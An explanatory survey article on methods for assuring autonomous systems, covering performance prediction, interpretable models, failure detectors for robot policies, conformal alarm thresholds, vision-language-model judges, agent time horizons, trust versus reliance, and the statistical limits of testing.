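# Methods for assuring autonomous systems: performance prediction, interpretable models, visualisation and model checking

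## What assurance is and what each method is for

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a given goal. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, and software agents that plan and carry out jobs on a computer. Assurance is justified confidence that such a system will behave as required, and engineers also use the word for the evidence that justifies this confidence. Much of that evidence comes from four families of methods: predicting how well a system will perform, using models that people can read, visualising what a system does, and model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a mathematical model for any that breaks a stated rule. This grouping comes from Israelsen's *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to inform people's trust in machines.

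### Why testing is not enough

Unlike an ordinary automated machine, an autonomous one can respond to situations its programmers did not foresee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, points out that this ability makes autonomous systems both valuable and hard to assure. Assurance shows a decision maker how much confidence the evidence supports, but it is not a guarantee. More confidence is needed when failure is more likely or would do more damage, and when more machines will be in service or will run for more years.

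Running a dangerous machine and watching for failures cannot practically give enough confidence in its safety, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Commercial aircraft need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will survive another *n* hours is about one half (exactly one half if every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand). Confidence about a billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

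Aircraft still get certified because engineers know a great deal about them before testing begins. They can explain what each critical part does, which hazards it controls and why the design controls them. They set this out in an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. This prior knowledge makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. On Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, someone already 95 per cent confident that a design contains no dangerous faults can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours after observing *n*.

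Machine learning removes much of that prior knowledge. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs look right on the training examples, but no engineer can then state why the network should be right elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little trust as possible in such components and surround them with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. But a guard on a driverless car also has to detect other cars, which usually takes more machine learning. Assurance therefore also requires grounds for confidence in the learned parts, and the four families of methods are different ways of looking for them.

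### A delivery robot and its three junctions

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer and must pass three road junctions on the way. At each junction it can cross, wait, or stop and call a human operator.

Engineers often describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, such as "at the second junction, car approaching". The actions are what it can do there. The transition probabilities, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the chance of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The rewards, *R*(*s*, *a*), score each step, with points for delivering the parcel and deductions for delay or damage. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

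A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. Planning or training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Because expected reward is an average, the best policy can still be unsafe. Suppose the robot loses one point for waiting for a car to pass and a thousand for a collision, and crossing at once leads to a collision one time in two thousand. Crossing at once then loses half a point on average, so the best policy is to cross at once, even though a robot that keeps following it will eventually hit a car.

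Real robots must also act without knowing their exact state, such as when a parked van hides the traffic or a sensor misfires. The model then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot works from a probability for each state it might be in. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use one for a robot vehicle that leads a convoy out of a road network while a pursuer hunts it. Ground sensors cover only some of the roads and sometimes raise false alarms. The vehicle can take a longer route that helps to locate the pursuer, or head for the exit and risk meeting the pursuer on the way. A human supervisor who does not know the planner in detail has to decide whether to accept its plan.

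### Hard and soft assurance

That supervisor and a safety inspector need different kinds of assurance. The inspector needs what Israelsen and Ahmed call "hard" assurance, which is structured evidence about whether a system meets a specification fixed in advance. The supervisor needs what they call "soft" assurance, which is any property or behaviour of the system that raises or lowers a user's trust. For the delivery robot, a test record showing that it stops at red lights is hard assurance, while a figure on the operator's screen giving the chance of a successful trip is soft assurance.

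Hard and soft assurance can fail separately. Hard assurance fails if the robot does not meet the specification, while soft assurance fails if the operator does the wrong thing after seeing it, even if every number on the screen was correct. Soft assurance can also influence people without any evidence to support it. Israelsen gives the extreme example of a "trust me" sticker on the machine, and expects its effect to be weak. A polished display based on poor data is more worrying, because the operator can't easily tell it from a good one.

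Designers need the most detail because they have to find and repair faults. *Algorithms for Validation*, a 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, collects the computational methods available to them. A regulator or certifier needs hard assurance in a form that an outsider can scrutinise. An operator has seconds or minutes and wants to know about the current trip. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, which describes the engineering association's transparency standard 7001-2021, makes a similar division: users need a simple account of what the system is doing and why, certifiers need to examine its processes, and accident investigators need to trace the internal steps that led to a failure.

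Regulators must also consider that the specification may be wrong. Dstl separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system is right for its intended use. If the delivery robot's specification omits cyclists, the robot can pass every verification check and still be unfit for the street. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, but validation cannot, because it depends on someone having thought of everything relevant, such as cyclists.

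Evidence made for certifiers can sometimes serve users as well. Israelsen and Ahmed cite a system by Raman and colleagues that lets users instruct a robot in structured everyday language. If the instructions are consistent, the software builds a controller that provably carries them out. If not, it shows the user which ones cannot be met together. The proof is hard assurance, and the explanation is accessible to users who have never seen a proof, though the design does not account for how the explanation affects their trust.

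### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out what became the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and automatic machines. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to follow it into bad decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or under-use, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms and by designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm on the delivery robot catches every fault but also goes off wrongly on one trip in a hundred. If a real fault occurs on one trip in a thousand, 10,000 trips bring 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so an operator who learns to ignore the alarm is reacting sensibly to a bad design.

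"Abuse" has two senses, and in both the fault lies with designers and managers rather than the operator. Parasuraman and Riley use it to mean automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people still doing it, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine does not do. A company that gives one operator forty robots to watch because the software allows it commits abuse in this sense, and makes misuse very likely. Israelsen and Ahmed use it to mean deploying a system in an unsuitable context, such as sending the robot into a district with tram lines when it has only ever operated among cars.

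Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives cases from transport and industry. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot on as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

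### Why reliance is a better target than trust

These failures concern reliance, which Lee and See distinguish from trust. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain and risky situation. Reliance is behaviour, such as using the machine, overriding it or switching it off. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, so asking people whether they trust the machine more or less is not enough to measure an assurance. A person may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also rely on machines to reduce their workload or explore what a system can do, whatever their level of trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted AI less than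 human experts but relied on it more.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an experiment in which trust ratings did not track people's use of an automated aid. Participants judged whether a picture held more blue or orange squares, saw the aid's advice, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings showed no detectable change in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The evidence for this is limited, because although the difference between the groups was clear, neither group's own trend reached statistical significance, and the analysis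 covers 80 online participants out of 139 recruited, after the researchers removed those who did badly on the task unaided. The experiment still suggests that a trust questionnaire would have missed a change in how much people relied on the aid.

Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should calibrate behaviour rather than reported trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance raised the trust people reported without a matching change in what they did. Lee and See prefer to calibrate trust itself to match what the machine can do, and they think researchers can measure trust consistently. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an assurance can only change what people do by changing what they believe or feel, so designers still have to work through trust. Behaviour is the better measure of whether the assurance worked,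 since the harm or benefit comes from what the operator does.

But more reliance is not always an improvement. Holland and colleagues counted a switch to the aid's answer whether the aid was right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that instead scored whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and a single rate of agreement doesn't show how often either happens. A test of the delivery robot's operators should therefore count both the bad crossings they stopped and the good ones they interrupted. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure appropriate reliance. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to people who supervise robots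 for a living.

Reliance can also involve more than accepting or rejecting advice. *How Can I Trust You?* describes a driver who relies on a car that steers, controls its speed and monitors its surroundings by leaving the automation on and watching the road less. With the delivery robot, reliance shows in whether the operator sends it out at all, how often they look at its camera, and how quickly they take over.

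### Four questions about one robot

Performance prediction estimates how well a system will do on a task or in given conditions before the outcome is known. An operator can use it to judge whether the robot will succeed on a trip before it leaves the depot. The estimate might come from simulated trips or from past trips in similar weather and traffic. It may be a probability, or just a signal that the trip is too doubtful to attempt without help. With a good prediction, the operator can decide to keep the robot at the depot in heavy rain without knowing why rain makes it fail.

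An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read and follow, so it shows what rule the robot uses. The rule might be "cross if the light is green and the nearest car is more than four seconds away; otherwise wait". A designer who reads this will notice that it leaves out cyclists, which a thousand successful trips through streets without cyclists would never have shown. Reading the rule does not show how often it works, because that depends on the traffic and on how well the robot estimates when the car will arrive.

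Many learned policies contain no readable rules. Visualisation can help show what the robot responds to, for instance by marking the parts of the camera image that most affected its choice to cross. Marks on the traffic light are somewhat reassuring, but if they fall on the shadow of a lamp-post, the robot may have learned something that holds only on sunny afternoons. A person still has to investigate what the marks mean, and may misread them.

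Model checking determines whether any possible behaviour breaks a rule. An engineer writes down the robot's decision process and a property such as "the robot never enters a junction while a car is in it". Software then works through every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. This can catch a policy that crosses in front of cars because collisions are rare enough for the risk to be worthwhile. Such a policy has an excellent average score, and ordinary test trips could easily miss the fatal one. The confirmation covers only the model, so if the model has no cyclists, the result doesn't show that the robot is safe around them.

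A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. A robot could have a 99 per cent chance of success on today's trip, a rule that seems sensible and a reassuring visualisation, and model checking could still find a counterexample.

### Two meanings of "model checking"

The term "model checking" is confusing because some authors use it for a statistical test of whether a model agrees with observations. Israelsen's 2017 survey mostly uses it this way. Under that heading, it describes Laskey's method, which compares the model in use with a simple alternative and calls for a revision when the data favour the alternative strongly enough. It also describes the "surprise index", which measures how unlikely an observation is if the model is right. The survey mostly covers formal proof under a separate heading.

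For the delivery robot, a proof might establish that no sequence of steps in the model ends in a collision. A statistical test would use last month's records to check whether cars still arrive at the second junction as often as the model assumes. A valid proof may no longer apply to the street if something has changed since the model was built, such as the position of a bus stop, and a model that fits the street perfectly can still contain a path to a collision. From here on, "model checking" means only the exhaustive search of a model's behaviours, and "model-fit test" means the comparison of a model with data.

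## Predicting performance from simulations and test runs

A robot's vision software often fails for reasons visible in the image, such as glare or deep shadow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, used this to build a failure predictor called ALERT. They ran a vision system on a set of images, recorded its accuracy on each one, and trained a second model to predict that accuracy from general image features such as colour and texture. ALERT needs only the image, so it can reject a bad one before the robot spends time analysing it. They tested it on several systems, including one for a ground robot that labelled every pixel as sky, tree, asphalt or one of five other categories. ALERT flagged the images with strong shadows or bad exposure, which a robot could skip while it waited for a clearer view.

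Zhang and colleagues argue that the information a model uses to predict a vision system's errors can rarely be used to correct them. A picture has an enormous number of possible labellings, and knowing that one is wrong hardly narrows down the rest. Knowing that the answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong would give the right one, but for these questions ALERT mostly finds pictures on which the answer is unreliable, such as a greyscale photograph when the question is whether something is red.

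ALERT deals with difficult inputs that resemble the training data. Zhang and colleagues left out inputs unlike anything in that data, so ALERT does not cover a delivery robot's first snowfall. It also does not use information about what the robot will do next, even though the same clear picture can come before an easy crossing or a hard one.

### Simulating a task before it starts

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, starts from the task instead. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give the full account of it. "Self-confidence" here means a set of numbers that software computes about its own chances. It has five factors:

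- Alignment with user intent: did the system turn the user's request into the right task and rewards?
- Model and data validity: does its model of the world match what its sensors report?
- Solver quality: do the planner's shortcuts still produce a good policy?
- Expected outcome assessment: will that policy probably lead to acceptable results?
- Historical performance and experience: how did earlier attempts at similar tasks go?

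Israelsen and colleagues have worked out calculations for only two of these, outcome assessment and solver quality.

Outcome assessment is needed because even the best possible policy can fail when the task is too hard, for example when every route to the customer crosses a flooded junction. The planner's expected reward is a poor guide to whether the robot will succeed, because it is an average and can conceal a mix of very good and very bad outcomes. Its scale is also arbitrary, since doubling all the rewards doubles the average without changing the robot's behaviour.

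The calculation has four steps. Suppose the delivery robot is about to leave the depot.

1. Software simulates the trip many times, using the robot's policy and its model of the streets. Say it runs 100 trips.
2. It adds up the reward on each trip. Say 70 trips earn 40 points, 20 trips earn 10 points, and 10 trips lose 60 points.
3. Someone sets the lowest acceptable total, *z\**. With *z\** = 0, the software averages the surplus above that line over all 100 trips, which gives *U* = (70 × 40 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 30. It averages the shortfall below the line in the same way, which gives *L* = (10 × 60) / 100 = 6.
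4. It maps the ratio *U*/*L*, here 5, to a score between −1 and 1. In the simplest case the score is (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*), which here is 24/36, or about 0.67.

A score of 1 means that every simulated trip beat the minimum, −1 means that every trip fell short, and 0 means that surplus and shortfall balance. A stricter minimum lowers the score. With *z\** = 20, the same 100 trips give *U* = 14 and *L* = 10, and the score drops to 0.17.

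The general formula is 2 / (1 + e^(−*k* log(*U*/*L*))) − 1, where *k* controls how sharply the score changes near zero, and *k* = 1 gives the fraction in step 4. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a user study of these reports, gives a shorter formula that omits the logarithm. The shorter formula can only produce scores from 0 to 1 when the minimum is zero, as it was in that study.

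Tasks with very different risks can have the same score. Israelsen and colleagues describe a task that earns 25 points or loses 5 with equal probability. *U* is 12.5 and *L* is 2.5, so the ratio is again 5 and the score again 0.67. This task falls slightly short half the time, while the delivery robot falls far short one time in ten. An operator who saw only the score could not tell them apart. The odds of meeting the minimum differ, at 9 to 1 for the robot and even for the other task, but they don't measure how bad a failure is. Showing both the score and the odds would therefore be better than showing either one.

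Rare disasters are harder for outcome assessment to capture. Suppose the robot earns 20 points on nearly every trip but has a collision once in 2,000 trips and loses 1,000 points. Its score is 0.95, but a batch of 100 simulated trips would include no collision about 95 per cent of the time, and the score would then be a perfect 1. Outcome assessment is therefore more useful for deciding whether a trip is worth attempting than for showing that it is safe.

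Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on a simulated doughnut truck that has to reach a customer before a motorcycle gang catches it. In 10,000 runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached the customer, and the score was below zero. The truck was following the best possible policy for its model, so the low score reflected the roads and starting positions. The score was higher on a network with more escape routes. The truck also lost points for every step on the road, so under its best policy it took risks to arrive sooner. The score therefore mostly measured how quickly the truck could reach the customer, and a supervisor who cared more about avoiding the gang would have needed a second score.

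Large problems have too many states to solve exactly, so planners search only some of them. Solver quality measures how good the resulting approximate policy is. Israelsen and colleagues compare its distribution of rewards with that of a trusted reference policy, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They add a sign to show which policy is better. Computing a reference policy for every new task would defeat the purpose, so they train another model to predict how the reference policy would have performed.

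Both calculations assume that the robot's model of the world is accurate, so leaving cyclists out of the model would not lower the score. The model-validity factor is meant to detect such gaps, but it is one of the three factors without a worked-out calculation. A system can also repeat its assessment during the task when something unexpected happens.

### Detecting failure while the robot works

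Many newer robots have no explicit model of the task that software could simulate in this way. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the plate", and directly outputs movements for a robot arm. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time on tasks they trained on, but only 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. An operator who can't predict which runs will fail needs a warning during the run.

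SAFE, a failure detector built by Gu and colleagues, reads the robot model's internal features, the numbers that the model's last layer computes just before it chooses a movement. When they plotted these features in two dimensions, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region and successful runs stayed outside it. In one run, the features moved into the failure region when the robot dropped a pot halfway through. A small classifier with one or two layers can therefore learn to turn the features into a failure score. Gu and colleagues trained the classifier on whole runs labelled as successes or failures, and it adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

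ROC-AUC measures how well the score separates failures from successes. It is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On tasks the detector had never seen, SAFE averaged 78.0 across four combinations of robot model and simulated benchmark. The best alternative, which averaged 73.9, used the same internal features but only compared them with stored examples of success and failure. Much of the useful information was therefore already in the features before SAFE's classifier was trained.

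The results behind the average also vary a lot. Most of SAFE's lead came from one benchmark, where it scored 84.8 and no alternative passed 75. On two of the other three combinations, at least one other method did better. The probabilities that a robot model assigns to its own outputs, an obvious candidate for measuring its doubt, averaged only 54 to 62 where Gu and colleagues could test them. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, one version of SAFE came first and the other roughly tied with the best alternative.

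### What a conformal threshold guarantees

To act on a failure score, an operator needs a threshold above which an alarm sounds. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases so that a stated error rate holds if new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the delivery robot has completed 99 successful trips, and engineers record the highest failure score on each. They sort the 99 scores and set the alarm just above the 90th lowest. If the next successful trip is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. This limit holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

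SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because normal scores early in a task may differ from those near the end. This version still guarantees that the probability of a new successful run ever setting off the alarm is no greater than the rate the user chose.

This guarantee covers only successful runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A broken detector that always gave the same low score would satisfy it, because it would never raise a false alarm. The guarantee also depends on the new runs coming from the same source as the old ones, a condition called exchangeability. If the 99 trips all took place on dry roads, the ranking argument doesn't hold for a trip in snow. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on tasks the detector had trained on and then tested them on new tasks, where the guarantee no longer strictly applied.

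### Detectors from 2026

SAFE's training labels are crude because they mark every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, even the good grasp is labelled a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) keep these easily collected whole-run labels but train the detector to give a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one. The detector can therefore learn which moments indicate failure without labels for each moment. They also train it to score a failed run higher, on average, after the sharpest rise in its scores than before it. They report balanced accuracy up to 11.7 per cent better than the strongest earlier classifier's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly identified, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

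*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector that doesn't need failed runs, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. The detector raises an alarm if the robot model's internal features lie far from those in its training data, or if its plans keep changing. These models plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the unused part of the old plan should roughly match the start of the new one. In tests on six real tasks, each sign worked well on some tasks and less well on others, and combining them gave steadier results than using either alone. The combined detector's scores still varied widely. Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for one robot model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for another on a task with cups.

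A robot can also do the wrong thing smoothly and consistently, and comparing its plans won't reveal that. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore pairs a consistency check with a second check that uses a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) to monitor whether the task is progressing.

None of these detectors comes with a guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide one for their detector, VLA-TuG, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They train it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it learns what leads up to a mistake. To set the alarm, they choose a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the detector must catch in time. They then try many thresholds on the calibration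 runs and keep only those for which the data support both limits with 90 per cent confidence. If no threshold passes, engineers know before deployment that the detector can't meet the requirement.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated this 14 times with different splits of the tasks. Depending on the target, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions. Where it did find one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, against at most 21 per cent for older ways of setting thresholds. Some of that advantage may arise because the procedure returns no threshold in hard cases, while an older method that always returns one is scored on those cases too. Fourteen repetitions are also too few to estimate the rates precisely.

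Bounds on both error rates also let engineers calculate a minimum probability that an alarm is genuine. If a share *π* of runs fail, and the detector catches at least a share *β* of the failures and wrongly flags at most a share *α* of the successes, this minimum is *πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*). With *β* = 0.7 and *α* = 0.1, at least about 64 per cent of alarms are genuine when one run in five fails, but the guaranteed figure drops to about 7 per cent when one run in a hundred fails. A detector that is helpful on an unreliable robot could therefore give mostly false alarms as the robot improves.

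Podolinsky and colleagues also retested SAFE, counting only the failures it caught before they happened. They averaged the results over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. On kinds of movement absent from training, VLA-TuG caught 39 per cent of failures in time and the stronger version of SAFE caught 30 per cent. On a real robot the figures were about 26 and 25 per cent. So the best current detectors still don't catch most failures on new tasks in time to prevent them, even when they are allowed quite a lot of false alarms. The exact figures also depend on Google's Gemini, the AI model that Podolinsky and colleagues used to mark when each failure began in the videos.

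### Can a vision-language model judge success?

Reviewing thousands of robot runs by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask vision-language models whether each attempt succeeded and treat the answer as fact. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested how reliable these answers are. They gathered 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, most of them involving real robots, and compared the verdicts of 13 models with the original labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

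Accuracy depended mainly on what a judge had to see. The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No model scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. In doubtful cases the models tended to call the attempt a success, and longer reasoning didn't help. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best model's score by 2.3 points. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

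Errors of this size distort comparisons between robot policies. Suppose a judge is right 77 per cent of the time on successes and failures alike. A policy that succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts will appear to succeed on about 72 per cent, while one that succeeds on 50 per cent will still appear to succeed on 50 per cent, so the measured gap will be about 22 points instead of 40. If the judge also makes more mistakes on one policy's videos than on the other's, it can rank the worse policy higher.

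### Predicting performance in new conditions

Before the delivery robot moves to another city, its operator would like to know how well it will perform there. Collecting images of the new streets is easy, but labelling them with the right decisions is slow, so several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. The simplest averages the system's confidence in its decisions. This average equals the system's accuracy if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right on 80 per cent of the decisions to which it gives an 80 per cent probability. But distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it encounters in use, can destroy this calibration.

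No method can estimate a robot's accuracy in a new city from unlabelled images without making assumptions. Suppose two cities have junctions that look identical on camera. In one, drivers slow down for robots, and the robot's yes-or-no decisions about whether to cross are right 90 per cent of the time. In the other, local driving habits reverse every correct answer, so the same decisions are right 10 per cent of the time. An estimator that has only the images and the robot's decisions receives the same data in both cities, so it must give the same estimate, which will be at least 40 points off in one of them. Real cities differ less than this, but unlabelled images alone can't establish how much less.

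Engineers often assume that the mix of situations changes while the right answer in each situation stays the same. They can then reweight old results to match the new mix. If the robot succeeds on 98 per cent of dry trips and 80 per cent of wet ones, and nine in ten of its test trips were dry, its overall rate is 96.2 per cent. In a city where half the trips are wet, the forecast is 89 per cent. The assumption fails if rain in the new city brings flooding that the old one never had. Reweighting also can't predict performance in snow if the robot has never driven in it.

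Failure detectors, like the robots they monitor, perform worse under this shift. By the measure described above, VLA-TuG caught about 68 per cent of failures in time on held-out runs of familiar tasks in one simulated benchmark, but 39 per cent on new kinds of movement. Navasardyan and colleagues point to similar losses in other detectors when scenes become cluttered, lighting changes or someone rewords the instruction. Training a detector on deliberately altered scenes recovered some of the loss.

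### Can learned simulators rank robot policies?

Real trials avoid many of these assumptions, but they are expensive. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers usually compare policies on 20 to 30 real attempts each, which is too few to tell with confidence which is better. If one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, the worse one will come out level or ahead about a quarter of the time after 25 attempts each.

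A learned simulator is a neural network, trained on recordings of robots, that generates the video a robot's camera would produce after each movement. It could allow many more attempts at little expense. It can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are wrong. If it overestimates every policy's success rate by ten percentage points, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong when the simulator overestimates some policies more than others. For example, it might show a gripper lifting a cup that would slip in reality, which would favour policies that grip objects less securely.

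The judge that scores simulated attempts adds its own errors. Navasardyan and colleagues describe WorldGym, a 2025 system that generates video of robot attempts and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether they succeeded. GPT-4o had reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the labels of one robot dataset, but it averaged only 0.69 across the sources in FailBench. The ranking of FailBench's 13 judges was almost the same on simulated recordings as on real ones, which is encouraging for simulation. But that result covers judges and conventional simulators, so it doesn't establish that learned simulators rank policies correctly.

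A few real trials can correct a simulator's estimate. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds on 85 per cent of 1,000 simulated trips. Engineers then run 50 real trips and simulate the same 50. The robot succeeds on 38 of the real trips and 42 of the simulated ones, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by about 8 points and the corrected estimate is 77 per cent. If the real and simulated results disagree on only four trips, the standard error of this estimate is about 4 points, compared with 6 points from the 50 real trips alone. If they disagree on eight trips, it rises to nearly 6 points. The simulator is therefore most useful when it correctly predicts the outcomes of individual trips, which engineers can only check by running some of those trips for real.

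### Forecasting whether a software agent will succeed

The performance of software agents is harder to predict because their jobs vary so much. The same agent might fix a bug and then plan a conference, and its average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on either. One approach is to build a capability profile, which rates the agent separately on abilities such as programming, specialist knowledge and keeping track of long instructions. Each new job gets ratings for how much of each ability it requires, and a statistical model trained on past jobs estimates the probability of success from both sets of ratings. An agent that programs well but loses track of long instructions would then get a high forecast for a short bug fix and a low one for a large migration with forty requirements. The forecast may be unreliable if the ratings are inaccurate or the job depends on something nobody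 rated.

A method that takes less work is to ask the agent for its chance of success before each job and record the answers. These forecasts need to be well calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 jobs. If it forecasts 60 per cent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which jobs to give it. A more useful agent would forecast 90 per cent on 50 jobs and succeed on 45 of them, then forecast 30 per cent on the other 50 and succeed on 15. The Brier score reflects this difference. It averages the squared gap between each forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The first agent scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.15.

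Task length also helps to predict performance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to results on tasks of many lengths, and the same curve gives a success rate for any other length. For example, if an agent had a horizon of four hours and its chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours were 1 / (1 + *t*/4), it would succeed on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of eight-hour ones. Someone who wanted 80 per cent reliability would therefore need to limit it to tasks of an hour or less, even though its time horizon is four hours.

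Such a curve averages over the tasks used to produce it, which in METR's case are largely software tasks. Two jobs that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, particularly if one has clear instructions and automatic tests while the other depends on unwritten knowledge about a company. Before using the curve for its own work, a company would have to check it against jobs the agent has already done there.

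## What records of deployed systems can show

A deployed system's operating record is evidence about how it will perform in the future. A record from real roads can include failures that no engineer thought to simulate. But using it to predict performance requires assuming that future driving will resemble past driving, and most disputes about field data are about that assumption.

### How many miles without a death?

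In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

Assume that every mile carries the same small chance *F* of a death, whatever happened on other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)^*n*. At the human rate, *F* is 1.09 in 100 million. The test should be long enough that a car this dangerous would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

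(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.00 / *F* ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A test that allows one death has to be longer. If *x* = *nF* is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of at most one death is (1 + *x*)e^(−*x*), which falls to 5 per cent when *x* is 4.74, after about 435 million miles. A test that allows two deaths takes about 578 million miles. The company also has to choose the test in advance. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after a death, a car that matches the human rate has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

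A car with a fifth of the human death rate would still have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the shorter test. Small improvements take far more driving to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing it. At five million miles a week, that would take more than 40 years.

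It takes less driving to assess the rates of more common events. By the same method, it would take 3.9 million miles without an injury to match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to match the rate of reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the better measure, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison works only if the driverless cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

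### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued more generally in 1993 that testing is an impractical way to show that software will almost never fail. Suppose every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, and a system then runs for *n* hours without failing. Its chance of running another *m* hours without failing is *n* / (*n* + *m*). For a 95 per cent chance, *n* has to be 19 times *m*, so the test would have to last 19 times as long as the service it was meant to justify. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written versions of a program as a solution, because engineers can't simply assume that the versions will fail independently.

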